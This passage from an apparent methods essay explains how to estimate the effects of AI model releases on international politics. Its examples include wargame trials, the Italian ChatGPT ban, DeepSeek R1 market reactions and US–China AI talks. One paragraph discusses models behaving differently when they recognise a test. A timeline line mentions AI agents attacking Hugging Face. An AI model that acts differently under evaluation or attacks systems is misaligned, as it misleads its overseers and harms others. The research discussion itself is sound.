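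Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by up to 8.3 percentage points. The language a model reasons in can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

An evaluator comparing a new model with its predecessor should therefore ask both the same questions many times, in several wordings. Even then, the results would only show whether the two models' recommendations differ. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice.

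### A trial of AI advice

To find out how a model changes people's decisions, an experimenter has to let human players use it instead of having it play in their place. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments and funders should pay for wargames of this kind. A trial could compare a developer's new release, model B, with its previous release, model A.

1. The organiser recruits current and former officials and other experts, and divides them into teams of five.
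2. Every team plays a mild crisis without AI, which shows how aggressive it is to begin with.
3. For a more serious crisis, the organiser draws lots to give each team no AI, model A or model B. Both models appear in the same chat window under the same name. Teams without AI get an ordinary search engine.
4. Each team chooses from a fixed list of actions. Specialists have already scored every action from 0 for talks to 10 for a nuclear attack, and the team's escalation score is that of its most severe action.
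5. Before the first session, the organiser publishes the main comparison: the average score with model B minus the average with model A.

Comparing the group that uses the new release with the group that uses an existing model gives an estimate of what the new release adds to the advice officials could already get. The group without AI shows whether either model has any effect. Naming one main comparison in advance stops the organiser from trying several and reporting whichever looks most striking.

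The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If σ is two points and δ is one, each group needs 63 teams. That makes 189 teams and 945 people, far more than Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years.

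The organiser can reduce this number by using scores from the mild crisis to adjust for how aggressive each team was from the start. If scores in the two crises correlate at 0.6, the requirement falls by 0.6², or 36%. The trial then needs 41 teams in each group, or 615 people in all, which is close to the size of the cyber wargame. Both the two points and the 0.6 are guesses, so the organiser should check them in a pilot.

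A simple count of nuclear attacks would need far more teams. In the severe cyber scenario, 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. If the rate with model A were also 9%, the trial would need about 220 teams in each group to detect a doubling with model B.

Suppose the average score is 5.5 with model A and 5.4 with model B. With 41 teams in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.8 to 0.6. This would be good evidence against an increase of a full point, but not against a smaller one. The organiser should also check the spread of the scores, since a model might make cautious teams more cautious and aggressive teams more aggressive without changing the average.

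A low score isn't always a good sign either, because a team that does nothing while a rival prepares to attack may invite the attack. The organiser could therefore have the rival prepare a real attack in half of each group's games and only hold an exercise in the other half. Good advice would help teams tell the two apart.

### From players to states

Even a clear result would not show how often governments use the model. Suppose advice from model B raises the share of simulated crises in which a team threatens nuclear force from 10% to 20%. If governments consulted the model in 30% of real crises and reacted to it as the players did, the share of real crises with such a threat would rise by three percentage points.

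A rival might also react to the model's existence, whatever advice it gives. An organiser could study this by adapting the four positions in the cyber wargame, so that a team's own side has the model, the rival has it, both have it or neither does. For example, a team might learn that the rival's army uses the model to find mobile missile launchers. If such teams put their forces on alert more often than other teams, that would be evidence that the model could weaken crisis stability even if nobody followed its advice.

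The players would be reacting to the organiser's description of the model, whereas real leaders learn about a rival's technology from spies, salesmen and newspapers, and may believe it is much better or worse than it is. A wargame also begins with a crisis already under way, so it can show how a model affects what people do next, but not whether the release made the crisis more likely or what a competitor would have released instead. None of these experiments shows whether the existence of a given model makes states less stable.

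### Would people and models act the same way in a real crisis?

Wargame players know that their decisions have no real consequences. Schneider and colleagues argue that several hours of discussion still engage people more than a survey does. When they gave wargame players and survey respondents the same scenario, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents. This shows that the players paid attention, but not that they felt the fear of a real crisis.

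The cyber wargame also had no opponent to respond to teams' moves. This concerned the designers at first, but many teams planned how they would respond if the other side reacted, and some saved their exploit for later. The designers used fictional countries so that officials could play without revealing secrets and wouldn't replay one familiar conflict. In the survey, 59% of players said they had thought of a real country, but they named many different ones.

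The players may not resemble the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. In the cyber wargame, 71% of players were American and only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts, though more than half were senior professionals. Lamparth and colleagues say their sample also leaned towards an American perspective. The designers assigned the technology at random, so the mix of players is unlikely to explain a large difference between groups. But a technology that makes American players overconfident might make Pakistani or Chinese players cautious, so an evaluator would need to repeat the trial in several countries.

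Jensen and colleagues repeated questions and shuffled the options to measure how sensitive the models' answers were to the prompt. They also tested whether their fixed options left out recommendations the models would otherwise have made. When they added "None of the above", models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers they checked, and mostly suggested combinations of the listed options or attached conditions to them. In a trial with human players, the players would write the prompts themselves, so differences in wording would be part of the effect the trial measures.

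A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and a crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" is easy to recognise as one. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the prompt stressed that the people being simulated were only playing roles. This is weak evidence that recognising a test has no effect, because all their prompts already described a wargame and newer models may be better at noticing. Payne answers a related criticism, that his Cold War setting led the models to behave as they did, by pointing out that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. Each could still have been treating it as a game. An evaluator could check for this by taking questions that players asked during a trial, removing every sign of a game and seeing whether the model still gives the same advice.

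## How can the effect be estimated after a release?

Once a model is in use, an evaluator can study what people and governments do with it in real life, not only in invented crises. The hard part is still estimating Y(0), the outcome without the release. Four common designs for this are interrupted time series, difference-in-differences, synthetic control and event studies. Researchers have applied all four to AI systems, but mostly for outcomes such as software output and share prices, which are much easier to measure than relations between states.

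### Interrupted time series: a propaganda site that adopted AI

An interrupted time series compares an outcome with its own past. The evaluator fits a trend to the months before a release, extends it and sees how far the later figures depart from it. The usual formula is

Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t − T)D_t + e_t

where t counts the months, T is the month of the release, and D_t is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The earlier trend is a + bt, the immediate jump is c, the change in slope is d, and e_t is random variation. After k months, the estimated effect is c + dk.

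Suppose governments issue ten new export controls on AI in the month of a release, and the monthly number has been rising by one every two months. If that trend continued, they would issue 16 in the same month a year later. If they issue 20 instead, the estimated effect is four extra controls that month. This estimate is right only if the trend would have continued without the release, which is a strong assumption in international politics.

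*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The date the site began using AI is unusually clear. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, such as the Russian broadcaster RT. From that day it published rewritten versions, one of which included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help them choose what to rewrite.

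After adopting AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its earlier busy period. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before this slump as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. A comparison with the slump would have given a bigger increase, and a trend line through it might have predicted that the site would soon publish almost nothing without AI.

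They also tested whether the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

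AI may not explain the whole increase in output. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that other changes inside the operation, such as new staff or money, led to both the use of AI and the extra articles. The site also changed its sources, from a few highly partisan outlets to a mix of Fox News and Russian state media. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch to AI, which gave any news site more to publish.

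The model the site used is also uncertain. Language models often misreport their own version, so the note is better evidence that the operators used OpenAI's technology than that they used GPT-3. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompts and repeated text to examine another campaign, and it tries to trace that campaign's articles only to a class of language models.

Even if the model was GPT-3, the study estimates only the effect of one customer adopting it, three years after OpenAI released it. It does not show what would have happened without GPT-3, because the operators might have used another model. It also does not show an effect on relations between states. Members of the US Congress repeated the site's false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, but the operators had created stories like that one separately from the rewritten articles, which probably served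 mainly to make the site look genuine.

### Difference-in-differences: Italy's ChatGPT ban

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. The estimate is

(change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a holiday or a worldwide crisis. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

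A suitable event occurred in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, and many of them record their work publicly on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, first looked at how often these developers published a finished version of their software. Among those who listed an organisation on their profile, the share who published on a given day fell by 1.0 percentage point in Italy during the first two working days of the ban, while it rose by 0.2 points in Austria and France. The estimated effect was therefore −1.2 points (−1.0 − 0.2), about half of the usual 2.4%. It disappeared over the next three working days.

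This result was weaker than it looked. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four outcomes for two groups of developers over those first two days, and only this one was significant. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A year later they replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which found no significant overall change in output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then studied the same ban over four months and found a loss.

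| Study | Developers | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two working days, then the next three | Software releases down about 50% for two days among developers with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant overall effect; less experienced developers about 10% more likely to produce something for two days |
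| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after | Productivity down 6.4% |

The two later studies differ even on who benefits from ChatGPT. In the 2024 study, less experienced developers produced more without it, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. Bonabi and colleagues found that access to it raised novices' productivity the most. They argue that a few days is too short to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But a longer period leaves more time for unrelated events to affect Italy and its neighbours differently.

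Kreitmeir and Raschky checked the parallel trends assumption with placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. In one test they pretended the ban had begun a week earlier, and in another that it had begun in the week before Easter 2022. Neither showed a similar pattern. An evaluator of a model release can run the same kind of test on dates when no developer released anything important.

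None of these figures measures the effect of ChatGPT's release on Italy. The ban took one product away from people who had been able to use it for four months, and they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI. Many also seem to have got round the ban.

### Synthetic control: a weighted mix of unaffected countries

Sometimes no single country makes a good comparison. Synthetic control combines several unaffected countries into one:

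estimated Y(0) = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ

The weights add up to 1 and none is negative. The evaluator chooses them so that the mix matches the affected country as closely as possible over the period before the release, and then keeps them fixed.

Suppose only country A gets a model, and the outcome is the number of formal protests it sends to other governments each year. A weighted average of the counts for country B (60%) and country C (40%) matches A's count exactly in the two years before the release.

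| Year | Country B | Country C | Mix (0.6B + 0.4C) | Country A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 8 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| One year before | 9 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| One year after | 10 | 20 | 14 | 17 |

The estimated effect is 17 − 14 = 3 protests. This assumes that the mix would have kept matching A, which is easier to believe if they matched closely for 20 years rather than two. The evaluator can also repeat the calculation for each unaffected country, as if that country had received the model. If A's gap is the largest of 20, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 20.

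In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more flexible version of this method to study how Italians reacted to the ban. They compared Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, in Italy and other EU countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, Italian searches were 52 points higher than predicted on the first working day and 21 points higher on average over the working week. Searches show only an interest in getting round the ban, but the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, also rose by about a tenth, which suggests that some succeeded.

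### Event studies: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

An event study looks for an unusual movement in a short window around an announcement, most often in share prices. The standard version, which *The Price of Permission* (2026) uses in a study of capital markets, first estimates how a share normally moves with the market. That study does so over the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The unusual part of the return on a given day is then

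abnormal return = r − (α + βm)

where r is the share's return, m is the market's return, α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly it reacts to the market. Adding up the abnormal returns in the window gives the total effect. The design assumes that investors did not expect the event and that no other important news about the company came out in the window.

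The best-known case is DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model whose developer reported very low training costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, a model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released 18 months later.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Window | 24–27 January | 15–17 July |
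| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia, the AI chip designer | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer | Not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors question how many chips AI would need. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, so it looked more like a new competitor to companies such as Zhipu.

These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against reading them as effects. Suppose Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 2. Its abnormal return in the R1 window would then be −17.0 − 2 × (−1.5) = −14.0%. But Nvidia made up between 6% and 7% of the S&P 500 at the time, so its fall accounted for about 1.1 points of the market's 1.5-point drop. The market's return was therefore a poor basis for estimating what Nvidia's shares would have done without R1, and subtracting twice that return removes part of the effect.

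The choice of time window can decide the result. Prices moved mainly between four and seven days after R1's release on 20 January, once data on its popularity had spread, so a window of two days after the release would have missed most of the reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses the release date as the date of the event, while *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) uses 27 January because public attention peaked then. But if evaluators choose a window because prices moved in it, they will find an apparent reaction to almost any event.

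The Kimi K3 window contained even more unrelated news. Companies were reporting earnings, investors were already revaluing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga says the falls in that window can't serve as upper limits on the release's effect, since other good news could have hidden a larger one.

Some of this noise averages out over many releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers 29 releases by five developers and finds that shares with high exposure to AI do better than others in narrow windows around the releases. If the noise is independent across releases, averaging over all 29 reduces it by a factor of √29, or about 5.4, but the result then describes a typical release rather than any particular one.

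The effect can also be positive for one group and negative for another. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) finds that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure when DeepSeek released its model. This is consistent with open models making AI cheaper to adopt. Nvidia's shareholders and its customers' shareholders could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same release.

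Share prices reflect expected profits, and a chipmaker's fall does not show whether the American government felt threatened. An evaluator could apply the same formula to a daily measure of tension between two countries:

abnormal risk = US–China risk − (α + β × global risk)

Suppose that US–China risk in the press usually rises by 0.3 points when global risk rises by one point. If fighting in the Gulf raises global risk by 40 points, the expected increase in US–China risk is 12 points. If US–China risk rises by 20 points in the week of a release, the other eight points are unexplained. This calculation removes the usual influence of a war elsewhere, but not the influence of other news about China that week.

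### Why the comparisons fail between states

Comparisons between countries rely on the no-interference assumption, which is that one country's access to a model doesn't change the outcome in another. Under this assumption, a country's military spending has two possible values, one with access and one without. If spending also depends on which other countries have access, with ten countries it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, one for each combination of countries with the model.

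The assumption was reasonable for Italian programmers, because a developer in Lyon had little reason to work differently when one in Milan lost ChatGPT. Governments watch each other much more closely. Suppose country A gets a model and raises its military spending by 3%. Its rival B has no access, but fears A's army and raises its spending by 5%. Difference-in-differences gives 3 − 5 = −2 percentage points, so the model appears to have reduced spending even though it led both countries to spend more.

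More generally, let b be the effect of a country's own access and c the effect of its rival's access, and suppose the two effects add. Comparing A with B estimates b − c, which is −2 points in this example. If both countries had the model, the release would have changed spending in each by b + c, which is 8 points here.

Interference affects synthetic control in the same way. In the table of protests, suppose that five of country C's 20 protests after the release were about A's use of the model. Without the release, C would have sent 15 and the mix would have been 12, so the true effect on A would be five protests instead of the estimated three.

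An interrupted time series avoids this problem because it needs no comparison country. It can include everyone's reactions if the outcome is a worldwide total, such as the number of crises. But it also includes the effects of other world events, and crises are too rare to show a clear trend.

The countries without access to a model are often the most likely to react to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, all rivals of the United States, among the places where people could not use ChatGPT.

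Project Glasswing created a similar divide between companies. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky could not get it. But the selected companies include some of the largest makers of browsers, operating systems and network equipment. A Chinese company that uses one of those browsers gets the same fixes, so its security may improve even though it never had the model. Comparing the two groups would make the benefit look smaller than it was. Anthropic also did not choose the companies at random, so they might have improved faster than the others even without the model.

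An evaluator can reduce interference by recording each country's own access and its rivals' access separately, as the cyber wargame did with its four positions. For example, the evaluator can estimate c by taking the countries without the model and comparing those whose rivals have it with those whose rivals don't. The evaluator needs to decide which countries count as rivals before looking at the results. Using a remote country with no reason to react as the comparison also reduces interference, but such a country is usually less similar to the countries being studied.

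### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US export control order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at first looks like a larger version of the Italian ban. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, on 9 June (eWeek, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), so the interruption lasted about 19 days.

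The order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, so researchers could not simply compare countries with and without the models during the interruption.

Other comparisons were still possible, because Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The table shows how an evaluator could use them.

| Question | Possible comparison | What else could explain a difference |
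|---|---|---|
| Did customers switch to other developers? | Businesses that had used Fable 5, and similar ones that used only Opus 4.8 | Opus customers may also leave, in case the government blocks their model next |
| Did governments buy from other suppliers? | Tenders in countries whose ministries relied on Anthropic, and in countries whose ministries did not | Ministries may avoid all American suppliers |
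| Did politicians call for national models? | Daily number of such calls before 9 June, from 9 to 12 June, and afterwards | The launch, the order and the G7 summit all came within nine days |

Suppose that 30% of Fable customers and 12% of Opus customers begin paying a rival developer within the 19 days. The difference suggests that the withdrawal caused 18% of Fable customers to switch. But if half of the Opus customers who switched did so because of the order, only 6% would have switched anyway, and the correct figure for Fable customers is 24%.

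The evaluator also has to distinguish a decision to switch models from an automatic fallback. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check which model their software falls back on when its first choice is unavailable. An app could have automatically sent its requests to GPT-5.5 on 12 June and returned to Fable 5 on 1 July without anyone at the company deciding to switch. A new contract with a rival, or continued use of the rival's model in August, would be better evidence of a decision.

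The interruption is a poor test of procurement because tenders take weeks or months, so few ministries could have adopted Fable 5 in three days. An evaluator could still check tenders later in the year for new conditions, such as a guarantee against foreign export controls or a requirement to host the model within the country. Such a condition would be evidence of lasting distrust even if the ministry kept its American supplier.

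European leaders quickly called for national models after the order. However, governments had been funding such models since 2023, and the G7 leaders would have met in Évian anyway. To isolate the order's effect, the evaluator could count only statements that mention it and compare politicians who had already supported a national model with those who had not. A first call from a former opponent would be more informative than another from a longtime supporter.

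The order's effect on allies also differs from the effect of losing the model. The withdrawal showed that the American government could cut off its allies' access without warning. National Law Review calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also came during the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use, so some foreign officials may have seen it as part of that dispute. A technical failure of the same length would have removed the model without sending a political signal, but popular models usually fail for hours, not weeks.

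The withdrawal also did not restore the conditions before the release. Foreign governments still knew what the models could do, and the selected companies presumably kept Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover it. A defence ministry that feared such a model on 11 June therefore had little reason to feel safer on 13 June.

Global risk indices can't isolate the effect either, because any difference between the weeks before and after 12 June would depend more on the war with Iran than on access to a chatbot.

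The best opportunity may have come after the controls ended, when Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations. An evaluator could compare how quickly American and foreign organisations that had used the model before 12 June repaired software flaws in July. This would estimate the effect of access much better than studying the worldwide interruption would. However, National Law Review notes that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to far fewer customers than Fable 5, so the sample would be small. The comparison would also measure the security of organisations, which is only an early step towards an effect on relations between states.

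### What usage data and threat reports add

Developers hold much of the data needed for these designs. Anthropic could see whether customers who lost Fable 5 went back to Opus 4.8 or stopped using its products, but not whether they had switched to OpenAI or Google. An evaluator would therefore need records from several companies or from a sample of customers who agreed to share theirs.

Location data can mislead as well. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN server in the Netherlands during the ban would probably have appeared in OpenAI's records as a Dutch user. Such users would have made use appear to fall in Italy and rise in the Netherlands, even if people in both countries used ChatGPT as much as before. A developer's records also contain little information about people who use its model through another company's product.

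An evaluator may have to act quickly to get the most detailed records. Anthropic said it required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. If it deleted the data as soon as that period ended, the records from Fable's first three days would have been deleted by 12 July. An agreement made before the launch could preserve totals by country, type of organisation and type of task without keeping anyone's conversations.

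Threat reports show how states misuse a model, which can't be seen in usage totals. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models assist with state propaganda, AI companies increasingly document state-backed misuse of their products. But misuse can rise for reasons unrelated to a release. *InfoOps Bench* reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images exaggerating the country's military strength during the conflict with the United States and Israel. A developer that released a model at that time might have found more Iranian misuse because of the war.

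Closing an operator's accounts doesn't necessarily end a campaign. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and the operators quickly set up similar sites. If a developer had closed their accounts instead, the operators could have opened new ones or moved to another company's model. The developer's next report might then show less misuse even though the amount of propaganda hadn't changed.

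Outside monitoring can help estimate how many influence campaigns a developer misses. *InfoOps Bench*, for example, automatically tracks content from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Suppose a developer finds 20 campaigns that use its model, outside researchers find 15, and six are on both lists. The developer has found six of the researchers' 15, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all campaigns, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from animals they catch, mark and release. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups find campaigns independently, but clumsy operators are easier for both to catch. The developer therefore finds less than 40% of the campaigns that the researchers miss, and the true total is higher than 50.

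## How can a government's decision be traced to one model?

To find out whether a model influenced a government's decision, an evaluator can investigate how officials reached it, a method political scientists call process tracing. The evaluator needs this method because a single decision has no comparison group. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, evaluators could compare customers who lost their main model with customers who kept theirs. But when the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, no second pair of superpowers had gone through the same year without the new models.

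### Four kinds of test

The evaluator first states exactly what the government decided and when, then lists the possible explanations. For each explanation, the evaluator works out which documents, dates and testimony should exist if it is true, and whether they would probably exist even if it were false. The evaluator searches for this evidence last, because someone who searches first can find a document to support almost any explanation.

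Suppose again that a government restricts chip exports five months after a model's release, and an evaluator suspects that the model contributed. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, named four tests for such a claim in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Test | Example of evidence | Chance of finding it if the model contributed | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
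|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A minister mentions the model in a speech that month | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Officials had read about the model before they decided | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | A leaked minute records that the model changed the minister's mind | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | A complete file shows officials adding the restriction because of the model | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

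An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little because officials read about many things that don't influence them. Smoking-gun evidence nearly settles the matter if found, but its absence means little because most of the relevant conversations leave no public record. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. Doubly decisive evidence can confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but it usually requires a nearly complete file, which governments rarely release while the decision still matters.

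The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the model contributed, divided by its chance if the model did not. The evaluator uses it to update the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the evaluator starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the model contributed, a probability of 25%. Finding that officials had read about the model in time raises the odds to 1/3 × 1.9 = 0.63, or 39%. The leaked minute then raises them to 0.63 × 20 = 12.7, or 93%. If a thorough search had instead shown that no official knew of the model before the decision, the odds would have fallen to 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033, or about 3%.

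When an evaluator multiplies by the ratios for two pieces of evidence, the second ratio must take account of the first piece. For example, two newspapers that quote the same official supply only one piece of evidence, so multiplying by a ratio for each newspaper counts it twice.

### When either cause would have been enough

A common definition counts a model as a cause of a decision if the government would have acted differently without it, but this fails when two causes were each sufficient. Suppose a government has a rule that it will open emergency talks if a foreign model passes a certain hacking test or if an AI agent breaks into one of the government's networks. Both happen on Monday, and the talks open on Tuesday. Either event alone would have triggered the talks, so the definition implies that neither the model nor the break-in was a cause.

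The philosopher J. L. Mackie and the legal scholar Richard Wright avoided this problem by counting a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the example, the model and the rule together were enough for the talks, but the rule alone was not, so the model counts as a cause. The break-in counts for the same reason.

The same question helps when no cause was enough alone. Suppose a cabinet acts when its concern reaches ten points. A model adds six points, a break-in adds five, and pressure from an ally adds another five. Any two are enough, so removing one would not change the decision, but each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

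The evaluator also has to show that the whole set of conditions was in place before the decision and that officials acted on it. If the talks open on Tuesday because of the break-in and the model appears on Wednesday, the model can't have caused them. Ordinary background conditions, such as the working telephones the talks needed, can also pass the test, so it makes sense to report only conditions that had recently changed or that someone could have changed.

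Passing the test shows that the model contributed to the decision, but not how much. In the Monday example, Y(1) − Y(0) is still zero, and a developer deciding whether to delay a launch needs to know that difference.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed a related method for public programmes, which usually operate among many other influences. *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001) starts with the chain of steps by which a programme should lead to a result. The evaluator collects the existing evidence for each step, writes an account of the programme's contribution, and identifies where a sceptic would attack it. The evaluator then gathers more evidence on those points and revises the account. The claim that the programme contributed is reasonable if people carried it out, the evidence supports the steps, and the evaluator has examined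 the other influences. Mayne later described a programme as a necessary part of a sufficient package of causes, which is Mackie's idea applied to evaluation.

Mayne's method can be applied to an AI model by treating the model's release as the programme. The method is good at exposing a missing step, but it is easy to write a plausible chain from release to government decision for almost any famous model. Process tracing is stricter because it involves checking whether the same evidence would exist if the chain were wrong.

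### What the United States and China decided, and when

The White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" late on 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The two governments would also create a channel for reporting incidents and would hold their next meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. China's foreign ministry gave a similar account the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

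But the leaders had agreed to open a dialogue four months earlier, at their summit in Beijing. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed this in the week after the summit. In July, sources told Reuters that the two sides would hold AI talks in September. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) described the talks as a significant outcome of the May summit. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

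An evaluator therefore has to explain two decisions: the agreement in May to open a dialogue, and the incident channel that the governments announced in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14–15 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to open AI talks |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
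| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development |
| 20 September | Bessent proposes a system for reporting AI incidents |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen |

The attack on Hugging Face, the release of Astra and Amodei's essay all came too late to have influenced the May decision. But an expected model can influence a decision before its release. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that Bessent said during the May summit that he foresaw a "step-function jump" in models from Google and OpenAI. The prospect of a model like Astra might therefore have mattered in May.

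### Did Mythos lead to the May agreement?

Mythos passes the hoop test of timing, and there is also direct testimony of its influence. Shortly before the summit, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that the two countries had quietly discussed an emergency channel, "prompted by shared alarm" over Mythos. Deccan Herald's *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push* reported that White House officials thought systems like Mythos made such a channel essential.

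This evidence is not conclusive, because the words about Mythos are the reporters' own. The quoted official said only that the governments should establish a "channel of communication" on AI. Both articles use that phrase, and the official was speaking to a group of reporters, so the articles may well draw on the same briefing. Suppose such reports are three times as likely if Mythos contributed to the decision as if it didn't. Starting from even odds, one briefing raises the probability that Mythos contributed to 75%. Counting the two articles as independent would raise it to 90%, which is probably too high.

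The change in American policy also fits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue Biden's talks with China, but that the team had seemed uninterested until "the past few weeks". Sullivan was no longer in government, so this is only weak evidence.

Bessent gave a different explanation in Beijing. According to Avcioglu, he said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead in AI. The two explanations are compatible. Mythos was good evidence of that lead, so it could have contributed to the talks by giving Washington confidence as well as by frightening officials. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* also reports that Bessent hoped to keep the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists, a concern that fits Mythos but would also fit other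 models.

Contribution analysis shows which parts of the case for Mythos are weakest.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mythos finds serious flaws in widely used software | Strong: Anthropic reported thousands, and banks hurried to repair theirs |
| American officials see a danger they share with China | Fairly strong: reports from before the summit |
| Chinese leaders see the same danger | Indirect |
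| The leaders agree to hold talks | Strong: officials from both governments said so |
| The talks make a crisis less likely | None yet |

On the third step, Deccan Herald reports that China, which had no early access to Mythos, suggested a formal dialogue before the summit. A former American official told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". But technologists don't decide foreign policy, and Beijing had another reason to talk, which was that it wanted American export controls to end. Chinese officials had steered the discussion towards those controls at the Geneva meeting in 2024.

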